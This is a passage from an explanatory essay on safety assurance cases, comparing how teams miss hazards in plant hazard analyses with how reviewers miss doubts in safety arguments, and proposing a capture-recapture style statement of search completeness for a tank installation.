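A formula that Rushby recommends for weighing evidence shows why. Good evidence should be much more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. One way to measure this for a claim C and evidence E, which Rushby takes from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

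(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) ÷ (P(E | C) + P(E | not C)),

where P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is 1 for evidence that could appear only if the claim were true, and 0 for evidence that is equally likely either way. The table applies the formula to the claim that a hazard list is complete, with invented probabilities.

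| Evidence | Probability if the list is complete | Probability if it is incomplete | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team diligently followed an accepted method | 95% | 90% | 0.03 |
| A second team with the same documents and training found nothing new | 90% | 50% | 0.29 |
| A second team with different documents and training found nothing new | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |

If most teams are diligent and most lists are incomplete, most incomplete lists must come from diligent teams. Diligence is therefore weak evidence that a list is complete. The second team's result is stronger evidence because that result would be surprising if the list had large gaps, especially if the two teams had little in common.

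Rushby also cites a theorem that helps show how much line 2 matters. If doubt is defined as one minus confidence, the doubt about the conclusion of a deductive step is at most the sum of the doubts about its premises. Suppose a team is 99.5% confident in its controls for each of 20 hazards, but only 60% confident that there are no others. The doubt about the conclusion is then at most 20 × 0.5% + 40%, or 50%. If the team removed all doubt about the 20 controls, the limit would fall only to 40%. A second search for hazards could lower the limit more than any further work on the listed ones.

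Rushby does have some impressive historical evidence. No civil aircraft has had a catastrophic failure that anyone attributed to software assured at the strictest level of the aviation standard DO-178. But this standard concerns whether software meets its requirements, which is why the 737 Max crashes do not count against the record. The record is strong evidence that people can check a program against a specification, but much weaker evidence that the people who wrote the specification had thought of every hazard.

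### How alike the two searches are

Several people who write about safety arguments compare doubts to hazards. Rushby writes that "a defeater to an argument step is like a hazard to a system." Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) say in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* that a hazard analysis is unlikely to find every hazard, and that likewise nobody will ever find every doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues liken the systematic search for doubts to hazard analysis.

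None of them supports the comparison with data. The comparison is a good guide only if people miss doubts for the same reasons they miss hazards, so it helps to look at the two procedures side by side.

| | HAZOP | Search for doubts |
|---|---|---|
| What people go through | Parts of the plant | Claims, evidence and inferences |
| Prompts | "No", "more", "reverse" and so on | Could the claim be false? Could the evidence be wrong? Could the conclusion fail even if the evidence is sound? |
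| What the prompts produce | "More flow" | "The evidence could be wrong" |
| What people have to supply | A cross-connection lets in extra liquid | The experts reviewed an old design |

In both procedures, it is mainly the last row that depends on what people know.

The main reason to expect a search for doubts to do better than hazard identification is that an argument is a document with a fixed number of steps, while there is no definitive list of things that can go wrong in a plant. Goodenough and colleagues also hold that there are only three types of doubt. If an argument has 50 claims, 30 pieces of evidence and 40 inferences, a patient reviewer can ask the right question about each, 120 in all. Software can also check parts of the structure, such as which claims still lack support.

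For some steps, this can settle the matter. Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a small program with four blocks of code, in which they want to rule out errors so gross that any run through the affected block would reveal them. One successful test runs three of the blocks, which removes three of the four doubts. Engineers may also doubt that they have identified all the blocks. They can remove this doubt almost completely with a software tool that lists the blocks in a program, whereas no existing tool can list all the hazards in a chemical plant.

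Many other doubts depend on knowledge that is not in the document. Goodenough and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. It has only one inference to question. A reviewer who knows nationality law may point out that birth in Bermuda would not be enough if both parents were foreigners who had not legally settled there. A reviewer who doesn't know the law could ask exactly the right question about the inference, study the argument for hours, and still not think of this exception.

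Rushby discusses a similar problem with scientific laws. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature, unless something rigid encases part of it, or someone is hammering one end flat, and the list of exceptions has no end. An engineer who uses such a law in a safety argument may overlook a condition the law depends on. Rushby regards this as a variant of overlooking a hazard and would deal with it the same way, by claiming explicitly that the stated conditions are sufficient and giving evidence for that claim.

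Safety arguments often rest on unstated conditions of this kind, and *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) cites them as one reason practitioners struggle to identify doubts systematically. A reviewer can question every statement in the document and still miss a condition that was left out.

An example from Bloomfield and colleagues shows how easily this can happen. An electrician has installed a new light, and the argument that it works rests on the bulb, the switch and the wiring being in order, plus a claim that these are the only things to consider. Doubting that claim leads to the discovery that each part might work now but fail soon, so Bloomfield and colleagues revise the argument to cover the future. Neither version considers a power cut, unless "wiring" is meant to include the supply. The omission hardly matters in an example meant only to illustrate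 the notation, but real reviewers may also stop after finding one thing that was overlooked.

The analogy between hazards and doubts is strong for doubts that depend on knowledge of the world, such as whether a test was realistic or whether operators will trust a sensor, and weaker for doubts that people can find by reading the argument closely or comparing two documents. Even so, two reviewers who looked for faulty reasoning in three published arguments mostly found different flaws, so even careful readers of a finite document may not find the same ones.

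### Doubts are harder to study

Even if people miss doubts as often as they miss hazards, this would be hard to show, because there is no accident record for doubts. In Rushby's retelling of an example from Bertrand Russell, Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock. It is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her evidence was worthless, yet nothing will go wrong that might reveal this. Similarly, a system can be safe even though engineers tested the wrong version of its software.

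Suppose 100 safety arguments, each for a different system, contain a serious flaw that nobody has noticed, but only ten of the systems are unsafe. If each unsafe system has a 20% chance of an accident during its working life, we would expect two accidents. The other 98 flaws would not appear in accident records. Even after the two accidents, investigators might report a physical cause, such as a broken valve, and never mention the safety argument.

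Incident databases are still a good source of doubts such as "this kind of sensor has failed before", but a poor source of the doubt that a test sample was too small, because nobody files an incident report about that. Gohar and colleagues want teams to record whether each doubt came from expert review, an incident database or a software tool, because each source has its own biases and gaps.

Doubts are also harder to match than hazards. Imagine that three reviewers all notice that the HAZOP team worked from an old drawing, on which the cross-connection did not appear. They might write:

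- "Liquid could enter the tank through a cross-connection."
- "The HAZOP results are for an old drawing."
- "The team may not have identified all the hazards."

These are a rebutting, an undermining and an undercutting doubt, but the reviewers had noticed the same underlying problem. A judge would therefore find complete overlap when matching entries by that problem and none when matching them by type.

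It is also unclear how to count doubts. The part of the keypad argument about ambiguous markings contains eight doubts, but Goodenough and colleagues count only six, because more specific doubts have replaced the two broad ones. If someone split one of the six into three, the total would rise even though no one had found a new problem. One doubt can also affect several parts of an argument, so two people could count it differently even if they agreed on what it was.

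### Why the percentages don't transfer

Figures from the hazard studies may not hold for doubts, even when the numbers are similar. The two reviewers' lists of flaws overlapped by 18% and the hospital teams' lists of failures by 20%, but the similarity is probably a coincidence. The 18% comes from only eight shared flaws, and the two studies had different rules for counting repeated entries.

There is also no single figure from hazard identification that can be applied to doubts. Overlap between separate hazard lists ranged from about 14% to about 80%, depending on the system, the people and how strictly someone matched the entries. With a range that wide, someone could choose a figure that makes a search for doubts look good or bad.

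Different arguments also raise different mixtures of doubts. Suppose a group of reviewers can find 90% of the doubts that are visible in a document, but 30% of those that require outside knowledge. If an argument has 60 visible doubts and 40 that require outside knowledge, they will find 66% of the total. If another has 20 and 80, the same reviewers will find 42%. So even an accurate measurement of the share found in one safety argument could be a poor estimate of the share found in the next.

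When one group has searched an argument for doubts, we should expect another group to find some that the first missed, especially if the two groups know different things. This expectation does not depend on any of these figures.

### Must people find every doubt?

Rushby demands that people find every doubt, even though they will probably miss some. He argues that a safety case should be "indefeasible", a term from the theory of knowledge. The people who write it must be so sure they have considered everything that no new information would change their minds. Bloomfield and Rushby use this standard to decide when to stop working on a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies their approach to advanced AI systems, also holds that a safety case is incomplete until people have dismissed every potential doubt or accepted it as residual.

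Rushby answers the objection that nobody can think of all the "unknown unknowns" by saying that the standard is valuable because it is so demanding. The writers of a safety argument have to argue that they have thought of everything, and reviewers have the clear task of finding something they overlooked. A good record of past doubts also makes it easier to deal with reviewers who raise trivial ones, since the writers can show they have already answered them.

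Goodenough and colleagues take the opposite view, that people will never identify all the doubts. The system's surroundings may change, or someone may use the system in a way nobody imagined. The best people can do is find as many doubts as is "reasonable and practicable" and base their confidence on those.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because in practice both let people stop when they can't think of any more credible doubts. Rushby says that, more realistically, an argument's authors need only be unable to *imagine* any information that would change their minds, and accepts that strictly speaking no safety argument can provide certainty. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that an argument based on a list of hazards really amounts to "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe". Rushby also thinks the standard suits predictable systems in predictable surroundings, such as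 conventional aircraft, and that a self-driving car on a busy motorway is a much harder case.

This is a weak stopping rule, because running out of ideas is poor evidence that nothing is left. The hospital teams had presumably run out of ideas, but they never listed omitted doses. The problem is more serious for Rushby, whose standard encourages authors to conclude that they have found everything.

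The scoring used by Goodenough and colleagues has a different problem, because it can reward a short list. A team that lists three doubts and removes all three scores 3 out of 3, which Goodenough and colleagues call total confidence. A team that lists 50 and removes 48 falls short of total confidence, even though it probably knows far more about the system. The total number of doubts reflects how hard a team searched, but Goodenough and colleagues say they are more interested in the doubts that remain.

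The hazard studies support Goodenough and colleagues on what people can achieve. Rushby's approach is better for deciding what to write down, because a reader can challenge an explicit claim about completeness and ask for the evidence. Rushby's demanding standard might also make people search harder, or it might just make them write more confidently, and it would take an experiment to find out which.

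### A claim that the evidence can support

The two ideas can be combined by keeping an explicit line about completeness but changing what it says. Instead of "we have identified every doubt", the safety case for the tank installation might say something like this, with invented figures:

> Two groups searched this argument for doubts. Group A, made up of the site's process engineer, an operator and a safety analyst, questioned every claim, piece of evidence and inference. Group B, a maintenance engineer and a software engineer from another company, used incident reports from similar tanks and a checklist of common errors in reasoning. Both groups had the same drawings, but only group B inspected the plant. Neither group saw the other's list until both had finished. Group A found 40 doubts and group B found 35. Twenty were on both lists, so there were 55 different doubts in total. We have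 removed 50 of them, and we explain below why we accept the other five. We do not know how many doubts both groups missed. Separate teams that search for hazards usually find some that the other team missed, but we know of little comparable evidence about doubts.

This is longer and less reassuring than the original claim, but much more useful to a reader. The reader can see from the job titles that neither group included an electrician or an emergency planner, which suggests where to look for gaps. The sentence about the drawings means that both groups may have missed anything the drawings left out, except what group B noticed on site.

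The most useful figures are how many doubts each group found that the other missed. Group B added 15 doubts to group A's 40, which suggests that a third group would also add some. The capture-recapture formula gives a total of 40 × 35 ÷ 20, or 70 doubts, of which about 15 are on neither list, and probably more if some doubts are easier to find than others. If group B had instead found 22 doubts, 20 of them already on group A's list, the estimated total would be 44, with only two on neither list. A reader would then have more reason to think that the search was nearly finished, but could not tell the two cases apart from a statement that every doubt had been identified.

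The weakest part of the statement is the evidence about how well such searches have worked in the past. A company could improve this evidence by keeping its own records. Rushby recommends that teams keep a record of the doubts people have raised, and the answers to them, to help later reviewers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calls for a way to investigate doubts that arise after a system has gone into use. If the company also recorded whether each of these later doubts was on the original list, it would know after a few years how often its searches had missed one. It still wouldn't know about flaws like Alice's stopped clock, which may never be discovered.

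If the new statement replaces "these are the only hazards", the conclusion no longer follows, because two groups may search carefully and the system may still be unsafe. One solution is to weaken the conclusion to "the tank is safe unless it has a hazard that the searches missed". Rushby points out that weakening the conclusion is logically equivalent to adding the missing premise.

To keep the simpler conclusion that the tank is safe enough, the people making the safety argument have to accept possible missed hazards as a residual doubt and estimate the risk. They could add a margin for unknown risks, as Benjamin and colleagues proposed for spacecraft, but the margin for a tank would need evidence from tanks. Whoever approves the installation can then decide whether to accept that risk or pay for a third search.
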